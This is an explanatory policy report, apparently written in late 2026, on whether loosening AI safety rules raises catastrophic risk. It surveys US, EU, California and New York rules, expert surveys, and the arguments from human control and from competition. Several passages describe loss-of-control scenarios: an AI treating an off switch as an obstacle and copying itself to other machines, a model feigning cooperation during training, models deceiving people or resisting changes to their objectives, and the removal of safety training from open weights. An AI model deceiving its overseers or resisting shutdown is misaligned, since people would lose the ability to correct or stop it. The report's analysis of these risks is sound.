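# Does weakening AI safety rules raise catastrophic risk?

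## What AI safety rules require, and which have been weakened since 2025

AI safety rules are requirements, in law or in AI companies' published policies, meant to prevent severe harm from AI. They apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since January 2025, governments have weakened some rules and added others. The Trump administration repealed the main federal order on AI safety and set out to override state laws, and the European Union postponed part of its AI Act. Over the same period, California and New York enacted laws on frontier models, and the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect.

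People who study and regulate AI disagree about how weakening the rules affects catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or very large economic loss. Many argue that the rules keep powerful systems under human control, so weakening them makes a catastrophe more likely. Others answer that the rules make careful developers or countries lose their lead over rivals, and that this lead matters more for safety than the rules do. A third group holds that the rules fail at their purpose and sometimes add to the danger.

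### Safeguards, thresholds and catastrophic risk

A safeguard is a measure that a developer applies to a model or its surroundings. Examples include filters that block requests for help with weapons, monitoring of what the model does, and security for its weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. Another safeguard is a staged release. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks. Fortune (2026) reported that it added another 150 organisations in June 2026.

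A safety rule is an obligation, while a safeguard is a measure a company takes, and either can exist without the other. A law may require a particular safeguard, or it may only require a company to state publicly which safeguards it uses. Most frontier developers describe their safeguards in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. These frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards.

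AI safety laws mostly use a compute threshold, meaning they cover models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Regulators like this measure because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model. But it tracks danger only roughly, because a company with better training methods can reach the same ability with fewer operations and stay below the threshold.

The California and New York laws also define a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, caused in one of three ways. The first is expert-level help from a model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The third is a model evading its developer's or user's control. The casualty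 threshold is far below human extinction, which features in much of the public argument. The definition includes cases where a model does exactly what its user wants, such as helping to build a weapon that then causes harm on this scale.

### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, compared existing definitions and found no consensus. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts, reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control. The definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does not necessarily imply that the loss is permanent. A 2025 bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a much broader definition,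 which includes a system that deviates from its operators' rules or works beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this would cover a coding assistant that edits a file its user told it to leave alone.

Stix and colleagues took twelve concrete scenarios from the literature and placed each on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They used economic impact as a proxy and came out with three degrees:

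- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily. Its cost stays below the level at which US security agencies class an event as a national one.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering. People can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as the extinction of humanity.

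They caution that the boundaries are not exact, and they don't estimate how likely any scenario is. The scale is useful here mainly because it separates claims that people often conflate. A series of contained incidents demonstrates only deviation, while a bounded loss of control could easily pass the $1 billion threshold in the state laws without threatening human survival. People who doubt the extinction scenario therefore still have a reason to care whether the rules work.

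Stix and colleagues also argue that researchers don't understand models' inner tendencies well enough to rely only on fixing them. They want organisations to limit where people deploy a model, which tools and resources it can reach, and which actions it may take. For instance, an AI agent that sorts invoices doesn't need the power to make payments. They want these limits, along with emergency plans, to stay in place permanently, because they think even a model that faithfully pursued its makers' goals could malfunction. Much of this falls to the organisations that use AI, whereas the California and New York laws place duties on the companies that develop it.

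### What a rule can demand

The lightest requirement is disclosure, where the developer must publish its safety framework or report accidents, and outsiders judge the result. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described the bill that became California's law as a transparency measure based on the principle of "trust, but verify".

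A testing rule goes further by requiring someone to examine the model for dangerous abilities. Much then depends on whether the tester is the developer, a hired auditor or a government employee. A minimum-safeguard rule prescribes the protection itself. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026).

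Under pre-release approval, a developer may not release a model until a regulator agrees, much as with a new medicine. Liability rules let the company choose its own safeguards but make it pay if its model does harm.

Any of these requirements can be set by law or by a company's voluntary policy. Companies must comply with a law even if they would rather not, but they can rewrite their own policies, and several have. The California and New York laws combine the two approaches by requiring large developers to write and follow a safety framework while letting them decide most of what it contains. A developer can therefore legally weaken a safeguard in its framework without a vote by legislators, though in New York it must publish any materially changed version, with its reasons, within 30 days.

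Governments can weaken a rule in five ways. They can repeal it, delay its start date, or narrow it so that it covers fewer companies or requires less of them. A higher authority can override it, which in the United States is called preemption when federal law displaces state law. Officials can also leave the text unchanged but not enforce it. Non-enforcement is the hardest to observe from outside because it produces no dated document.

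### How a rule could prevent a catastrophe

An AI safety rule can reduce catastrophic risk only by changing what developers do, so the claim that weakening a rule raises that risk depends on three steps. First, the rule must lead a company to do something it otherwise wouldn't, such as run a test, hold back a release or secure its model weights. Second, that change must make people better able to correct, restrain or shut down the system, or to keep it away from someone who would misuse it. Third, that control must prevent a disaster that would otherwise have happened.

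Each link between a safety rule and a lower risk of catastrophe can fail separately. Developers might take the same precautions without the rule because they fear lawsuits or bad publicity, so repealing it would change little. They might comply fully with the rule but use safeguards that do not restrain the model. Or the rule might work for every company it covers, but a developer it does not cover might cause a disaster. In that case, slowing the covered companies could even have made matters worse. Showing that repeal raises risk therefore requires evidence both that companies would drop their safeguards without the law and that those safeguards make people safer.

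### What governments loosened

The first and clearest repeal came on 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump, on his first day back in office, revoked President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order, issued in October 2023, required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Developers had to describe their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests.

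Its replacement, Order 14179, followed three days later. The order, whose title begins "Removing Barriers to American Leadership" (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, 2026), required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI.

The repeal removed less than the attention it drew would suggest. It ended a disclosure duty, but the country had never had a federal minimum safeguard or an approval requirement. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, lists the order as defunct and classes it as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished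 the regulation when Trump took office. The government's testing body continued under Trump with a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Republicans in Congress next tried to override the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove that provision.

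Trump returned to the same aim with Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, which set out a policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It directed the Justice Department to challenge conflicting state laws in court. States whose laws the administration found onerous could also lose some federal broadband money. The department announced its AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. Only Congress or a court can strike down a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and financial pressure on states.

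Through most of 2026 members of Congress continued to consider preempting state AI laws, now in exchange for federal rules. In June Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026); a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Senate negotiators were working on a similar deal in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would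 impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. It is hard to say whether such a draft would loosen or tighten the rules without knowing which state duties it would remove and how often the federal government would use its new power.

The EU loosened its AI rules by delaying some of them. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU's AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month. It postponed the Act's duties for one group of high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for another from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act classes systems as high-risk according to their use, for example in hiring, credit, critical infrastructure or medical devices. The delay matters to people whom such systems judge or treat, but it has little bearing on catastrophic risk because it left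 in place the separate duties on developers of the most powerful models.

### What governments tightened

Those European duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Stix and colleagues note that it includes loss of control among the risks that developers have to assess and mitigate.

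California followed with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, and with each new model they must publish a report summarising their assessment of its catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report such risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, including any loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

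New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, became law on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The agreed version has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. It requires developers to describe their measures "in detail", while SB 53 requires them to describe their "approach". Unlike SB 53, it also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee compliance.

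| | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 (expected) |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

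The RAISE Act was also weakened before it took effect. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After lobbying by the technology industry, negotiations with Hochul removed the prohibition and cut the penalties by 90%. The act still counts as a tightening because New York had no such law before, but it lost the only clause that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. Neither state requires developers to meet a particular safety standard. Of the laws in the table, only the EU's directly requires developers to reduce the risks they find, and it lets them make the first judgement about what is enough.

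### The position in December 2026

The newest federal commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord is a set of pledges on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

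The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies and published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor just by signing a contract. The Accord is more like a developer's own safety framework than a statute, because it is a promise and a signatory that misses a deadline does not break the law.

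Alongside the Accord, the government has gained more direct influence over model releases. An order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The framework that developed around this access remains unpublished, and Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

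Three bills in Congress would give federal control of AI a legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from the summer drafts.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. In Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors had promised safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Under the December draft, government evaluators would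 work inside AI companies and test models before even internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain in capability and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They see the timetable as the bill's biggest problem because most measures would start only after 18 months, though the emergency power would apply almost at once.

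Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require approval before developers release any advanced model, and would have independent organisations do the testing. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers. It is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the July version, has not formally joined the new one. If the present Congress does not pass the three bills before it ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

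Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which it circulated to lawmakers and which leaked in October. A company spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the bill would require frontier developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a robust security programme (*Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, New Vision, 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood, and argued that it might make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. The two descriptions are compatible, because the draft would add duties that federal statute does not contain but could weaken the control over releases that the administration now exercises without a statute.

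## The argument that loosening the rules erodes human control

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives one of the fullest statements of the view that weakening safety rules makes a catastrophe more likely. He argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. Part of his answer is about the race itself, such as whether leads last and whether rules slow innovation. He also argues that deregulation removes the tools people need to keep advanced AI in check, citing in support Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report.

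Abiri mixes this claim with others, including some about deepfakes and election propaganda. The part about catastrophic risk comes down to five premises:

1. Highly capable AI systems may act against their developers' intentions, or people may use them to do great harm.
2. The companies that build the systems would bear only a small part of that harm.
3. Competition penalises a company that is more careful than its rivals.
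4. Binding rules supply testing, accident reports and the power to stop a dangerous model, which companies do not reliably supply by themselves.
5. If people lose control of a sufficiently capable system, they may never regain it.

The conclusion is that removing the rules raises the risk of catastrophe. Much of the argument is the familiar case for regulating pollution, in which a factory's smoke harms its neighbours and a factory that cleans up loses business to one that doesn't. The claim about irreversible loss is more unusual, and it makes this a case for having rules before the first disaster rather than just at some point.

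### Why a company would spend too little on safety

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. To see how externalities affect spending on safety, suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs society $100 billion. The expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Suppose also that the developer would bear 5% of the damage through lawsuits and lost business, so its own expected loss is $50 million. It can buy basic testing and then add a stronger set of safeguards.

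| | Cost | Chance of an accident afterwards | Expected loss avoided by society | Expected loss avoided by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic testing | $20 million | 0.5% | $500 million | $25 million |
| Stronger safeguards | A further $100 million | 0.2% | $300 million | $15 million |

The developer pays $20 million for the testing because the testing saves it $25 million. It declines the stronger safeguards, which would cost $100 million and save it only $15 million, even though they would save society $300 million. The developer can make this decision even if it judges the danger accurately.

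The same result holds in general. Let *s* be what the developer spends on safety, *p(s)* the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *H* the total harm and *f* the fraction of it that the developer bears. The developer minimises *s* + *f* × *p(s)* × *H*, so it stops spending once another dollar would prevent less than 1/*f* dollars of expected harm, which is $20 if *f* is 5%. Society would want the developer to keep spending until another dollar prevented only one dollar of expected harm.

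Competition further weakens a developer's incentive to test. If basic testing delays the release and rivals take $10 million of business in the meantime, testing costs the developer $30 million in total and saves it $25 million. A company that considers only its profits would then skip even the basic tests. A rule requiring every rival to test would prevent most of that lost business, because no company could win customers by skipping the tests.

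Governments can face the same pressure. Abiri cites a report from Harvard's Belfer Center on the American nuclear programme, whose leaders went ahead with weapons tests without being sure how they would affect the atmosphere. They worried more that deterrence would fail.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch when they surveyed AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts rated AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave developers of general-purpose models and governments the most responsibility for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues describe this as moral hazard, where whoever controls a risk does not bear the harm. They also worry that the two responsible parties could weaken together, because a developer under competitive pressure has a reason to lobby for lighter regulation.

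This argument depends on the fraction of the harm that a developer bears, and 5% is only an assumption. A company whose model caused $1 billion of damage, the threshold in the California and New York laws, might lose more than that in customers and market value, which would give it enough reason to be careful without a law. The argument is stronger when the damage exceeds what the company owns, as it would in a pandemic, because a court cannot collect the rest.

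If AI caused human extinction, its developers would die along with everyone else. One of the surveyed experts pointed out that each developer's employees are also in danger from every other developer's recklessness. But a company's leaders would weigh that danger against profits they stand to receive, while most of the people exposed to it would have no share in the profits and no say in the decision.

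### What binding rules add to a company's promise

Many developers already test their models and let outsiders examine them, but supporters of binding rules object that these companies can stop whenever they like. Third Way, a US think tank that wants mandatory vetting of frontier models, raises this objection to voluntary testing at CAISI, the federal testing body. It adds that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for reliable and systematic assessments. A law that required testing without funding the testers might therefore achieve little.

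The Frontier Model Forum coordinates risk management among its members, which include every major frontier AI developer except Elon Musk's xAI. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticises the forum because it has no statutory authority, membership is voluntary, and no government supervises it. The article proposes copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American securities firms govern themselves under binding rules that the government can approve or change.

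Disclosure raises the same problem. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that when a model behaves dangerously, the public shouldn't have to rely on its developer to disclose it voluntarily. It calls for a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. This would also help insurers, who currently have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic risk. Insurance could narrow the gap in the example above, because a developer would pay for some of the risk in advance through its premiums.

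Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the White House Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise concludes that the Accord will work only if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

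Wheeler (2026) also makes the case more broadly in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, which discusses the need to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. He does not favour detailed commands. In a 2024 article for Brookings, he and Blair Levin started from the duty of care, an old legal principle that anyone who provides a good or service must anticipate and reduce the harm it may do. They wanted the government to oversee safety standards and leave the industry more freedom over its practices. People who accept the argument about human control can still disagree about whether it calls for a licence, a supervised industry body or a general duty backed by the courts.

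Abiri adds that the tools of oversight depend on one another. A company rewarded for releasing first has less reason to attack its own model to find weaknesses. Developers can also game a compute threshold that nobody enforces. On this account, weakening enforcement damages several rules at once, even if legislators don't change their wording.

### Why irreversibility carries so much weight

People usually make a dangerous technology safer by studying its failures. After an air crash, investigators look for the cause, and manufacturers or regulators make changes to prevent another crash like it. People die before the problems are fixed, but the method works because those in charge can still act on what they learn.

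Abiri thinks this method would fail for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems that match or exceed human abilities in strategically important areas such as planning. He argues that if such a system had the wrong goals and enough power, nobody could recall, patch or contain it after deployment. It might treat an off switch as an obstacle to its objective and copy itself to other machines for protection. He quotes the legal scholar Bryan Druzin and two co-authors, who write that with AI "we might only have one opportunity to get this right", while slower dangers such as climate change leave some room for trial and error.

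If this argument is correct, keeping an unnecessary rule is a much smaller mistake than repealing a necessary one. A government can repeal the unnecessary rule later and lose only what it cost in the meantime, but it can restore the necessary one only if people still control the system when the mistake comes to light. Even a small chance of permanent loss can then justify an expensive rule. For example, a rule that costs $1 billion a year pays for itself if each year it removes a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss.

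The same arithmetic has a weakness: there is no agreed value for human extinction, and a large enough one will justify almost any rule at almost any probability. Abiri avoids the calculation by arguing that precaution has few downsides even if AGI is never developed. That is itself an assumption, and people who believe the rules forfeit a valuable lead reject it.

His evidence that the loss would be permanent is also mostly theoretical. To show that nobody could contain a superintelligent system, he cites a paper based on computability theory, the study of which problems a computer can solve at all. Such results show that no single procedure can correctly judge every possible program, but engineers might still be able to contain a particular system. Similarly, programmers routinely prove that particular programs will eventually stop, even though no general method can determine this for every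 program.

On Stix and colleagues' scale, only strict loss of control is permanent. A contained incident can serve as a warning if someone reports it and if small failures resemble large ones. A reporting rule is therefore more valuable than its light demands suggest, because other companies may not learn from an unreported incident. But Abiri has grounds to doubt that small failures resemble large ones. A system might learn to feign cooperation during training while pursuing a different aim, and its developer would then see few small failures before a large one.

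Abiri offers a precedent for acting before the first accident. Biologists voluntarily paused some research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to assess the risks. They agreed to continue under strict containment, with precautions graded by risk, and their conclusions became the basis of official US guidelines in 1976. Abiri points to the decades of research that followed without a documented public health incident. The episode shows that experts can agree on precautions in advance without ending a field of research. It is weaker support for binding law, because the pause was voluntary. The absence of incidents also doesn't show how many the containment rules prevented.

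### Misuse and loss of control

The first premise covers both the danger that a person uses an obedient model to do harm and the danger that a model disobeys. The evidence for each is different, and they call for different rules, so a reader can accept the argument for one and reject it for the other.

In a case of misuse, the model does what its user asks. Abiri's main example is biological weapons. According to a report he cites from RAND, a research organisation, language models reduce the education and knowledge needed to work with known biological agents by supplying protocols and troubleshooting help. He lists protections including evaluating models before release, making developers liable and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that sell DNA would do the screening, so weakening an AI law could leave that protection in place.

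Society could respond to an attack and learn from it, but it could not take back a model whose weights were already public. Abiri's sources describe how people shared the weights of Meta's first Llama model through file-sharing networks in 2023, and how researchers later showed that they could cheaply remove the safety training from a version of Llama 2. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can still monitor, change or withdraw it.

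Humans would lose control of an AI system only if it pursued something its developers did not intend, escaped their notice or resisted correction, and was capable enough to succeed. Abiri points to experiments in which models deceived people or resisted changes to their objectives, but he has to extrapolate from those to a system that nobody could stop. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as leaving no clear way to regain control, so the open question is how likely it is.

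A rule can reduce the risk of misuse but do little about loss of control, or vice versa. Requiring approval before public release makes it harder for criminals to get a dangerous model, but it comes too late if the model escapes control while its developer is still using it internally. The draft SAFE AI Act would address this by requiring tests before internal use. Requiring a working off switch, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, may stop a system that has escaped control on the developer's own computers, but it doesn't help if someone has copied the weights to another machine.

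### Where the argument depends on the particular rule

The conclusion follows only if the removed rule was helping to maintain human control. Abiri concedes that he is not arguing for any particular regulatory approach, only against the assumption that oversight undermines security. He therefore offers no way to tell a useful rule from a useless one, and he uses "deregulation" to mean removing requirements to label synthetic videos as well as removing controls on the most dangerous models.

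Among the recent changes, the argument applies most directly to New York's RAISE Act, which lost its ban on releasing dangerous models. The repeal of Biden's order is a weaker case, because officials lost information they could have used to spot a danger, but no power to block a model. The argument barely applies to the EU's delay of its rules on AI uses such as hiring and credit.

Even if a rule is useful, the premises show only that repealing it raises risk, not by how much. They hold whether repeal raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 1.01% or to 2%, and a government weighing safety against other goals needs to know which. The conclusion also holds only if everything else stays the same. If a rule reduces one danger but increases another, repealing it could lower the total risk.

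If caution loses a company business, as the argument assumes, a country acting alone can protect that company from domestic rivals that would otherwise cut corners, but not from foreign ones. Abiri recognises this and calls for countries to verify one another's safety measures and agree on shared limits. His case against a single country loosening its rules also assumes that other governments would respond by loosening theirs. He cites political scientists who warn of such a race to the bottom, but their warnings don't show that governments have behaved this way over AI.

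### What 272 experts expected

The survey by Saeri and colleagues quantifies some of these dangers. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and may then revise their own estimates. The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

The survey covered 24 types of AI risk, and experts estimated severity only for the types they knew about. For each type, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming that companies and governments continue their existing practices (business as usual) and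 once assuming that they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks (pragmatic mitigations).

"Governance failure" was one of the 24 types, which the survey defined as regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI, leaving people unable to manage the risks properly. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the experts gave it a 14% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual, and between 5% and 10% with mitigations.

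| Type of risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | 14% | Between 5% and 10% |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some harms twice. For example, a government's failure to regulate could contribute to a cyberattack that also belongs under weapons. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40%, reasoning that such failure directly causes other harms, especially racing between developers and unsafe deployment.

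The averages also depend on a broad definition of catastrophe. Another expert noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole were flourishing. The figures therefore do not measure the chance of mass death or extinction.

The estimates may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panelists were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best general forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but these are hard to compare with the panel's because the tournaments used a far higher threshold of around 800 million deaths.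 Only nine panelists listed a frontier AI company as their employer.

A survey like this can show that informed people take a danger seriously and which precautions they expect from whom, but it can't establish how often catastrophes will happen, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the answers against. The fall between the two columns shows that the panel expected additional precautions to help. But the researchers deliberately kept their description of those precautions brief, so each expert may have imagined a different mix of laws and company measures. The researchers also did not ask which of these would work.

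Neither scenario involved weakening a rule. The last round also ended before Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, so the experts' idea of business as usual did not include it. Using these figures to predict the effect of a repeal requires assuming that removing an existing rule does about as much harm as adding a new precaution does good. That assumption would overstate the harm of repealing a rule that companies were ignoring, and could understate the harm of repealing one that was holding back a dangerous release.

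## The argument that safety rules cost the lead over rivals

Many supporters of looser rules agree that advanced AI could be dangerous. But they argue that rivals are building it too, so a rule that slows only careful developers would leave the technology to careless ones. American officials who make this argument usually mean China, while people in the industry may also mean another company.

### The case from competition

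US Vice President JD Vance made the best-known statement of this argument at a summit in Paris in February 2025. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he told other leaders he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said American companies led because the country had let them experiment, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military purposes.

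A month later, OpenAI and Google made similar arguments to the White House, which had asked for advice on an AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It pointed to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It also counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that such laws might help China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

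OpenAI proposed that companies voluntarily work with the federal government on testing and security in return for protection from state rules on frontier models. Its example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 and that was stricter than its successor, SB 53. Google complained in its submission that policymakers had focused disproportionately on the risks of AI. Both companies stood to save money if the government agreed, so their account of what the rules would cost them is weak evidence.

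David Sacks, an investor who served as Trump's AI and crypto czar, has made this argument most persistently. In June 2025 he called it a fallacy that America was so far ahead of China that it could do as it liked, CIO Dive reported. When the White House released its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) that July, he called the consequences of losing the race "unthinkable", according to Fortune (2025). The plan told the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfered with the commission's work, and ordered a review of past Federal Trade Commission cases that might unduly burden AI innovation.

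In June 2026, after leaving the post, Sacks estimated that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). He was arguing against "an FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

These speakers do not always mean the same thing by the race. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) described an administration focused on market share. Sriram Krishnan, who worked for Sacks, defended selling American chips to China, arguing that the sales took revenue from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and so slowed their progress. That may be a sound way to win customers, but someone who thinks safety depends on reaching the most advanced AI first has reason to worry about selling a rival the equipment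 to build it.

### Why a lead might make the world safer

The argument bears on catastrophic risk only if a lead makes people safer as well as richer. Supporters argue that a careful developer that builds a very powerful system first can choose its safeguards and influence the standards that others adopt. They also argue that a developer well ahead of its rivals has time to stop and fix a dangerous model, while one whose rival is a week behind may feel it has to release the model anyway.

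When the rivals are countries, the argument is also about values. Abiri describes the fear that an authoritarian government would reach AGI first and use it to entrench surveillance and repression worldwide. This fear partly answers the argument that rules are needed because people could never undo a loss of control over AI. They might also never undo the rule of a government that controls the only AGI, so irreversibility is a reason for caution about both outcomes and does not by itself favour regulation.

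Another reason is that safety research may need access to the most capable models. Researchers learn how a system fails by experimenting on it, and a weaker system may not fail in the same way. If a law required proof of safety before anyone could build or use a model, it could prevent the research that would supply the proof.

Abiri replies that researchers with full access to today's leading models still struggle to correct the models' deception and other failures, so they lack understanding rather than access. But access could be necessary without being enough. His better reply is that regulated development can leave room for research through adversarial testing and staged release. The objection about access is weak against a rule on public release, because the developer can study the model internally in the meantime. It is stronger against the draft SAFE AI Act, which would require government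 tests before internal use, though the delay would depend on how long the tests took.

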